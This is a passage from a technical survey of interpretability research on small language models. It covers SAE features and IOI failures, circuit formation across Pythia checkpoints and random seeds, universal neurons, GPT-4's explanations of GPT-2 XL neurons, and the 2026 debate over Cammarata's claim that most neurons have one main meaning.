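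An SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect. SAE features could still help a probe if they made the relevant property easier to learn from few examples or easier to separate from misleading cues. However, comparisons with well-designed probes trained directly on the activations have found little evidence that they do.

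### SAE features and IOI errors

The indirect object identification (IOI) task allows a stricter test of SAEs because researchers already know many of the variables GPT-2 small has to track to do it. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues compared SAE features with these variables. Leask and colleagues cite that work as a replication of the IOI circuit using SAEs.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether SAE features can explain GPT-2 small's mistakes. They gave the model 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects and recorded the feature activations in Bloom's layer-8 SAE, averaged over the last three tokens. The model answered 239 prompts correctly and failed on 61.

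Of the 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between successes and failures. The strongest, feature 17,491, had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its Neuronpedia label concerned cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that used it, compared with 19 of the other 255. The word may have activated the cryptographic meaning, which then interfered with the choice of a name.

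Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks, and the explanation failed all of them:

- When they ablated the feature on the 45 prompts about keys, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering.
- A classifier that used the 100 most telling SAE features predicted failures no better than one that used the ordinary activations (0.927 against 0.929 for the area under the ROC curve).
- When they generated new sets of prompts with five seeds, the model always failed on most of the sentences about keys, but feature 17,491 was the strongest signal in only one set.

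The feature was only detecting the word "keys", which is among the last three tokens of a sentence ending in "gave the keys to". Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scoring also raises doubt, because it counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure. A model that wrote "the" after "gave the keys to" would fail without having confused the two people. Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names, and GPT-2 small almost always gave the right one the higher score.

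Their study still found a real effect of the object on the output. Zhang and colleagues traced a related effect of the object through attention heads. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's SAE feature had a more readable label than any of those heads, but it did not help identify a cause.

### The 2026 survey's verdict

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating different claims as one. A feature can steer a model without matching anything the model normally computes, and an accurate label does not make a feature useful.

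Researchers have found that an SAE's ability to recover the true features depends on assumptions about the data. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers cannot check whether they have chosen the right number. Low reconstruction error is not enough evidence, because an SAE can reconstruct the activations from the wrong features.

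Researchers regard a feature label based on a few selected examples as weak evidence of interpretability. A better label predicts where the feature will be active in new text, including cases designed to mislead. Even then, the label describes what the feature responds to, not what the model does with it. To claim a mechanism, researchers also have to intervene on the feature, separate its effect from the SAE's reconstruction error, and test the later steps that supposedly depend on it.

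The survey gives no overall ranking for utility, because results change with the task, the baseline and even the prompt. In one study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when researchers can already name and label the property they are looking for. For steering, they recommend trying directions taken straight from the activations before using an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want a reusable list of features to explore. SHIFT is such a case, since it depends on features that a person can read and judge.

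## Comparing training checkpoints and random seeds

Researchers exposed one weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by training them again from a different seed. They can test a language model the same way, though retraining it takes far more compute. GPT-2 small is a single set of weights from the end of one training run. Those weights don't show when head 9.9 became a name mover, or whether a GPT-2 small trained from different random starting weights would have name movers at all. Researchers need checkpoints saved during training to find out when a mechanism forms, and repeated training runs to find out whether it forms every time.

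### Pythia's checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model for 143,000 steps, with about 2.1 million tokens of text in each step. They saved the weights before the first step, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 steps. The checkpoints are therefore closely spaced over the first billion tokens and about 2.1 billion tokens apart after that, up to 300 billion. Models of every size processed the same text in the same order, so two models of different sizes have been trained on the same data at any given step.

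The public data also let researchers rerun part of the training with altered text. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on the targeted benchmark. In another case study, they found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more accurate on questions whose terms were common in the training data, but only after about 65,000 steps. Smaller models mostly did not show this pattern. Such experiments connect behaviour to training data without identifying the mechanism that links them.

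### Circuits during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", and choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". They ranked each model's connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

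Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same amount of text, and beyond a certain size they did not learn faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The attention heads these tasks rely on appeared at about the same time as the abilities. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", formed at a similar time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to confirm that these types of head belong to Pythia's circuits, so timing is not the only evidence for a causal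 link.

The timings are approximate because there are only three checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens. A head that formed at 4.3 billion tokens in one model and 6.2 billion in another would first show up at the same checkpoint in both.

Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role while head 11.0 took on more of it. Performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggested that self-repair might help keep it steady, but they did not test this.

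To find out whether the method of solving IOI had changed along with the heads, they divided the circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads set the logits. For each step they calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen heads} \to R}}{\Delta_{\text{all earlier heads} \to R}}$$

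where $R$ is whatever receives the signal and $\Delta$ is the effect on the logit difference of altering that signal by path patching. Suppose that altering what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and altering what every earlier head sends them lowers it by 2.0. The S-inhibition heads' share is then 60%.

Once a circuit had formed, these shares changed little for the rest of training. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that set the logits. The same steps occurred in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads instead. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, Pythia's copy-suppression heads help the model by lowering the logit of the wrong name, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium.

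The measure is good at showing that a known mechanism persists, but it is poor at revealing a new one because Tigges and colleagues chose the heads at each checkpoint by testing for the functions described in 2022. A share of 60% leaves 40% to other heads, whose contribution could change during training without anyone noticing. The three steps are also a fairly coarse description. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small follow them without reproducing the model's mistakes.

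The full list of components was less stable than the steps. The researchers compared lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

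A head's role can change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 is a name mover after 10 billion tokens but not in the finished model. The description of the three steps is correct for both.

### Features during training

Tracking features through training is harder than tracking heads, because SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids this problem. It is an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once, with one shared list of features for all of them. If $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the activation vector that checkpoint $c$ produces for a given token, then

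$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,\mathbf{x}_c + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

The feature activations $\mathbf{f}$ are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder. A feature's decoder vector can therefore be long at one checkpoint and close to zero at another, which indicates that the model gained or lost the feature between them.

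Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, and then stayed level. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the middle layer at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much ablating it would affect the choice of verb at each checkpoint, and divided each effect by the sum of all three, ignoring signs. Some of the features that mattered most were:

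| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fragment "ists", as in "capitalists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the fragment "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

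The early features mostly detect particular strings of letters that happen to indicate a singular or plural noun, while several of the later ones detect grammatical categories. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off, so a benchmark score would not have shown it.

Because the shares are relative, effects of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 give the same shares as effects ten times as large, so a feature with a share of 0.99 at one checkpoint may still matter little there. The feature descriptions are provisional because they come only from the text on which each feature was most active. The importance of the "man" feature almost vanished at 4 billion tokens and then returned. Other features may have performed the same function in the meantime, or the crosscoder may have divided the information differently.

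*Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes a similar approach to the matrix that turns vectors into logits. Each token keeps one code per feature throughout training, while the feature's direction may change from checkpoint to checkpoint. Researchers can then track how a feature grows or fades without matching features between separate dictionaries.

### Repeated runs of Pythia

The similar timing across sizes could depend on the order of the training text, which was the same for all the original Pythia models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices matter by training 45 more models. They added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and each new run had different starting weights and a different text order. They published about 7,000 checkpoints.

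Most runs developed similarly. Regardless of seed or model size, accuracy began to rise after about 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens), around when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads form. The researchers also trained probes to read grammar, sentiment and other properties from the models' activations. The probes' scores rose and levelled off almost in parallel across sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. The researchers did not trace circuits in the new runs, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly similar checkpoints in every run of the 14-million-parameter model. The timing therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular order of training text.

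Runs with similar scores nevertheless gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Chance-corrected agreement settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for small models. Still, the overall score is clearly much more reproducible than the individual answers.

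Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with lower accuracy. The researchers used summary statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five phases, and these two runs left the usual sequence well before their scores fell. This could have served as an early warning, but the final accuracy became predictable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The predictions also rest on just these ten runs, so a good fit mainly means that the method can tell the two outliers from the rest.

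### Neurons that recur

Neurons can't be matched between runs by number, because neuron 500 in one run has no special connection to neuron 500 in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matches by behaviour instead. They used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which a Stanford project had trained from different seeds, and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four models of the same size whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

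With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons from each layer and subtracted the result:

$$\text{excess correlation} = \text{mean best match among neurons} - \text{mean best match among mixtures}$$

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but did not claim a principled basis for that cut-off. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.75, compared with 0.20 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.55 and qualifies. By this test, only 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, along with just over 1% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

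The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, and one is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Universal neurons are inactive on most text and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single feature, while most other neurons have activations closer to a bell curve. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, and more than 80% of them were still universal at the next stage examined. Ablating them significantly raised the loss.

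A search for matching pairs of neurons would miss any property that two models both represent as a direction spread over many neurons, so the low percentages do not mean that 95% of what each model learns is unique to it. They are still discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a model neuron by neuron, because most of the labels would apply to only one set of weights.

### How many heads can switch the answer

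*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares IOI circuits across the same five Stanford versions of GPT-2 small. The test uses two prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so the right answer is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but, at the final token only, replaced the outputs of a set of heads $S$ with those heads' outputs on the second prompt. The replacement succeeds if the model now prefers "John".

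Let $\mu_S$ be the share of prompt pairs on which this works. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more often than a threshold $\tau$:

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

This number can't be compared with the 26 heads of the published circuit, which are meant to reproduce the behaviour. He and colleagues count the heads needed to redirect the model while the rest of it keeps running, so a few heads that send a signal to many others may be enough.

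The researchers tested all 16,384 possible subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model on 2,048 prompt pairs. In case this shortlist had missed a smaller set, they then tested each of the 144 heads individually and all 10,296 pairs. All six models answer at least 98.9% of the prompts correctly.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
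| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads from the published circuit. This makes sense because changing their signal redirects the name movers. Each retrained model needs two heads, and the only sufficient pair always has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Judging by depth alone, these could be an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Matching head numbers across models are a coincidence, so head 10.7 in the seed-49 model need not resemble the copy-suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

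Several results lie very close to the 90% threshold, but at any threshold from 48% to 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two. The seed may not have caused this difference, because Stanford trained the other five on OpenWebText instead of OpenAI's own data, used its own training recipe, and scaled attention differently in each layer.

The retrained models can be compared more fairly with one another, and their circuit sizes do differ at a 95% threshold. Seeds 21, 81 and 777 still need two heads, while 49 and 343 need three. The difference is small, since the best pairs' success rates range only from 90.5% to 97.5% and the threshold falls in the middle. Similarly, during training of the seed-21 model, the 95% circuit size went from two to three and back between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, while the best pair's success rate moved only between 93.7% and 96.3%. The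 success rates in the table are more informative than the circuit sizes, which exaggerate such small changes.

Claims close to a threshold also take more prompts to verify. He and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen prompts a researcher would need to confirm each circuit size with at most a 5% risk of asserting a false claim. The median was 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair is well above 90%, and 93,916 for GPT-2 small, whose best three heads only just pass. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. In these models, testing every candidate on just 100 prompts and trusting the best score led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

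### A kind of model or one set of weights

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways two networks can be alike. The networks can give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual components that do the same job. Comparisons between training runs give much stronger evidence for some of these similarities than for others.

The main steps in IOI are common to a kind of model. They recur in Pythia models of several sizes and persist through training, even when the heads that carry them out change. General types of head, such as induction and previous-token heads, also form repeatedly. Other findings are specific to one set of weights: which heads do each job, how many heads it takes to switch the answer, whether the negative heads help or hinder the model, and most explanations of single neurons.

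It is less clear whether the findings about GPT-2 small's mistakes on IOI, such as the influence of the object in the sentence, apply to other training runs. Separately trained Pythia models agree only moderately on individual answers, so another GPT-2 small might well fail on different sentences for different reasons. The five Stanford models could be used to test this directly.

Someone who has learned how GPT-2 small works can therefore start on a retrained copy knowing which steps to look for and how to test for them, but has to locate the components again, which automated search makes easier. It is uncertain how widely even the steps are shared, because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, in which case models of the same kind could differ in their methods as well as their components.

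## What individual neurons do in GPT-2 XL and Pythia

A description of a neuron usually applies to only one set of weights, but researchers can study the same weights again, as they have with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in the model in 2023, with little success. Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project, studied the neurons again at Goodfire in October 2026 with newer tools, and now estimates that most of them have one main meaning.

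### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every one. The idea of using GPT-4 for this was originally Cammarata's. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the procedure, which has three steps:

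1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages that activate the neuron, with its activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two, according to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023). If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ the simulated one, and a bar marks an average, then

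$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Cunningham and colleagues later scored SAE features in much the same way.

An explanation can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to "January" and "February" but GPT-4 explains it as "months of the year". The numbers here are invented:

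| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| war | 0 | 0 |
| February | 8 | 10 |
| ship | 0 | 0 |
| June | 0 | 10 |
| August | 0 | 10 |

The score is above 0.99 on the first five tokens but falls to 0.55 when "June" and "August" are included. Passages chosen for strongly activating the neuron will often mention January and February, so the mistake may not show. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

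Even by this lenient measure, most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the study that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had a score of at least 0.8. The average was 0.15, and scores fell in later layers, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons.

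*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes a stricter test of the best explanations. If an explanation is right, the neuron should be active on all the texts that mention the concept and on no others. Let $P$ be the share of activating texts that mention the concept, and $R$ the share of texts mentioning the concept that activate the neuron. A common way to combine them is

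$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the invented neuron, $P$ is 1 because only months activate it, but $R$ is 2/12, so $F_1$ is 0.29. The mean $F_1$ on 300 of the highest-scoring GPT-2 XL explanations was 0.56. The researchers also intervened on neurons to test whether they carried the concept named in the explanation to the model's output, and found little or no causal effect. An explanation that GPT-4 considered nearly perfect could therefore be wrong about when the neuron was active and fail to describe its role in the model.

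OpenAI had warned about the second problem. The method describes which text a neuron responds to, but not what effect the neuron then has. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences.

### What the 1.7% counts

Reports on Cammarata's new work compare it with a much lower figure from 2023. Hindustan Times (2026) gives that figure as 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, which would be about 5,200. That is roughly five times the number of neurons that scored at least 0.8, so if the 1.7% counts neurons above some score, the cut-off must have been lower than 0.8.

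The 1.7% figure reflects the explanation method as well as the model. Any of the other 98.3% of neurons could have scored low because it had several unrelated meanings, because its one meaning was hard to put into a short sentence, or because GPT-4 explained it badly. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples.

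### Sparse probing on Pythia

Also in May 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues published *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which started from concepts instead of neurons. They chose more than 100 properties of text, such as being in French or being Python code, and searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect them.

Their method, sparse probing, trains a small classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons from one MLP layer:

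$$\hat{z} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability that the text has the property. A simple way to choose $S$ is to take the neurons whose average activation differs most between text with and without the property. The researchers then measured $F_1$ on new text. If a probe with $k = 1$ does nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron is enough to detect the property.

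A probe's errors can also help show what a neuron represents. A neuron that is active on nearly all French text but also on much other text may be polysemantic, or may represent something broader than French. If it is active on only a small part of French text and on nothing else, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. The choice of comparison text also matters, because a probe for politicians trained only on politicians and random words may just detect people.

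Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to broad properties such as Python code. In the early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated phrases, and the model represented each phrase by a combination of neurons. In a simplified version of one of their examples, neuron A is active on "social security" and "prime minister", and neuron B on "social security" and "ice cream". Only "social security" activates both, so the two neurons together identify it. Ten neurons used in pairs could represent 45 phrases this way, though with more errors when several phrases occur close together.

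Gurnee and colleagues also found signs in the weights that the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers used substantially more superposition than the rest. In toy models, superposition goes with large input weights and negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless several signals arrive together. The average property needed fewer neurons in larger models. As model size increased, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, others split into narrower properties, and many did not change.

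The researchers considered it out of reach to prove that a dedicated neuron has only one meaning, because they would have to rule out every other meaning. EleutherAI updated the Pythia models after the experiments, so a neuron that the paper identifies by number may not do the same thing in the version people download today.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-4's explanations were lower in later layers, but in Pythia the early layers seemed to have the most superposition. These findings may not conflict, since they come from different models. Both could also be true of one model if late neurons often have a single meaning that is too abstract for a short explanation, in which case a low score would be poor evidence of superposition.

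### Recursive generalization

Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) reports that Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, appeared on Goodfire's site on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had helped establish the older view. In 2020, he and other researchers presented a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, as a textbook case of unrelated meanings because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

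Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread such cases. In extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in his newsletter, he blames poor tools, poor explanations, networks that had learned badly, and a process he calls recursive generalization. In this process, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training, so its meanings are connected even when the connection is no longer obvious. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

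Under superposition, by contrast, a network uses the same neuron for unrelated things because they seldom occur together. The two accounts could both be true. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished the observation that neurons have several meanings from superposition, which is one explanation for it.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from cases where a neuron's proposed meaning predicts something new. He reinterpreted the InceptionV1 neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables and foxes' faces but not to a snail's shell. In a newer language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to apparently random strings in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and he reports a similar result from translating the Bengali.

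The InceptionV1 example is weaker than it first appeared. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

A more general difficulty is that almost any list of things has something in common. Dean W. Ball, writing in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* (2026), illustrates the theory with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all linked by the meaning "made in Italy". The example also shows how easy it would be to find a link after the fact. One check would be to mix examples from several neurons and ask the same person or AI system to find a common meaning. If they succeeded nearly as often as with real neurons, their success on real neurons would be weak evidence that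 those neurons have a common meaning. SAE researchers ran a comparable check with random networks, and the results undermined much of the early evidence from description scores.

If the theory is right, the related meanings should also appear one after another during training, each close to an earlier one. Researchers could test this on Pythia's checkpoints, but not on GPT-2 XL.

### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

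Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, with positive and negative values counted separately.)

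| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Coverage | all 307,200 neurons | random sample of 500 | preliminary audit |
| What counts as success | GPT-4's explanation passes some threshold | one main meaning | one main job per pole, often with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The sample size is the smallest of the problems. If the 500 neurons are a random sample, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true share by the same standard would be between 66% and 74%.

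The standard changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 an explanation had to predict activations on new text, token by token. In 2026 a neuron counts if it has one main meaning, and in Qwen it may also have offshoots. The "iy" neuron could meet the 2026 standard. Under the 2023 procedure, an explanation that mentioned only the letters "iy" would have lost points every time the neuron responded to "do it yourself". Counting poles may make the Qwen figure even more generous, since a neuron with one meaning for positive values and an unrelated one for negative values would count as two successes. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good but in some ways overstated, also objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable.

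The rise from 70% to 90% does not measure progress in method either, because the models differ. Cammarata says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, neurons in GPT-2 XL really are harder to recognise than those in Qwen, and results from the older model underestimate how recognisable neurons are in the newer one.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also use AI tools but start from the opposite assumption, that polysemanticity is widespread. In *NeuronScope*, they use several cooperating AI agents to explain neurons that respond to multiple distinct concepts. They agree with Cammarata that older methods, which explained each neuron in a single pass, described such neurons badly, but they disagree about whether a better description should contain one concept or several. Either kind of description can be readable without being right, so the better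 test is how well it predicts the neuron's activations on unseen text.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its business is interpretability, and investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the count, though it is not evidence against the observations. Anyone can do so by downloading GPT-2 XL and rating another 500 neurons. Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and he has promised a companion paper with the technical details.

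### What a list of neuron meanings would leave out

Outsiders received the essay more warmly than specialists did. Ball and another OpenAI employee suggested it might prove historic. One observer Mowshowitz quotes said that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao from the 2023 project, only thought it was fine.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Pythia study, said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several examples still looked polysemantic.

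His deeper objection, which would apply even if the 70% were right, is that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. In Hindustan Times's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The Pythia study contains a more ordinary example. In its simplified case, "social security" had no neuron of its own and was represented by neurons A and B together, so a list of each neuron's separate meanings would omit it. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more. Such a list could also miss the role of weak activations, since Mowshowitz, in summarizing the claim, allows that they may have some use outside a neuron's main meaning.

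Cammarata expects the problem to get easier as more of the network becomes clear, as in a crossword, where every answer restricts the others. On this view, researchers should map the whole network first and then see which parts contribute to deceptive behaviour, rather than search for a "deception" neuron. He also now thinks of a neuron more as a gate that lets some signals through and blocks others than as a noun. That would address OpenAI's old complaint that explanations ignored what a neuron does to later layers, but researchers would have to trace each neuron's effects, and the 70% and 90% figures count only meanings. He calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

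### Patience or better tools

The looser standard accounts for some of the improvement from 1.7% to 70% between 2023 and 2026. GPT-2 XL's weights did not change in that time, so the rest must come from better tools and more thought about the same neurons.

Cammarata reinterpreted the InceptionV1 neuron by thinking more about it, without any new tool. He had seen its images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might show. He says the answer came to him in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying that model. This required the model to stay the same long enough for him to change his mind about it.

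For GPT-2 XL, the tools probably mattered more. Hindustan Times says he worked with modern AI tools, and the 2023 study had already found that more capable models wrote better explanations. OpenAI predicted at the time that its method would improve as models did. Few people would have the patience to decode web addresses and translate Bengali for even one neuron, but AI systems can now do this sort of work quickly for thousands.

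Researchers could measure these contributions separately, because OpenAI published its explanations for all 307,200 neurons and the code for generating and scoring them. They could have a 2026 model explain Cammarata's 500 neurons and score the results with OpenAI's original method. Any rise over the 2023 scores for the same neurons would come from better tools. They could also apply Cammarata's looser standard of one main meaning to GPT-4's original explanations to see how much of the rise comes from the change of standard.

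## Whether the findings carry over to newer and larger models

Cammarata rated neurons in both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, but few findings about old models have been tested even that much on newer ones. A particular circuit, a general type of mechanism and a method of analysis can each carry over without the others. For instance, the IOI heads might have no counterparts in Llama 3.1, even if Llama has heads that suppress copied words and activation patching works well on it.

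### One task in six models

Researchers can't match attention heads one by one between models with different numbers of layers and heads. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares directions in the activations instead. It defines an algorithmic core as a small subspace of the activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs in separately trained models.

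Schiffman first tried the idea on three tiny transformers trained from different random seeds to predict the same four-state random process. Each had a 3-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The three cores were almost perpendicular to one another, but their contents had a correlation of about 0.99 after a change of coordinates, so the networks held the same information in different directions.

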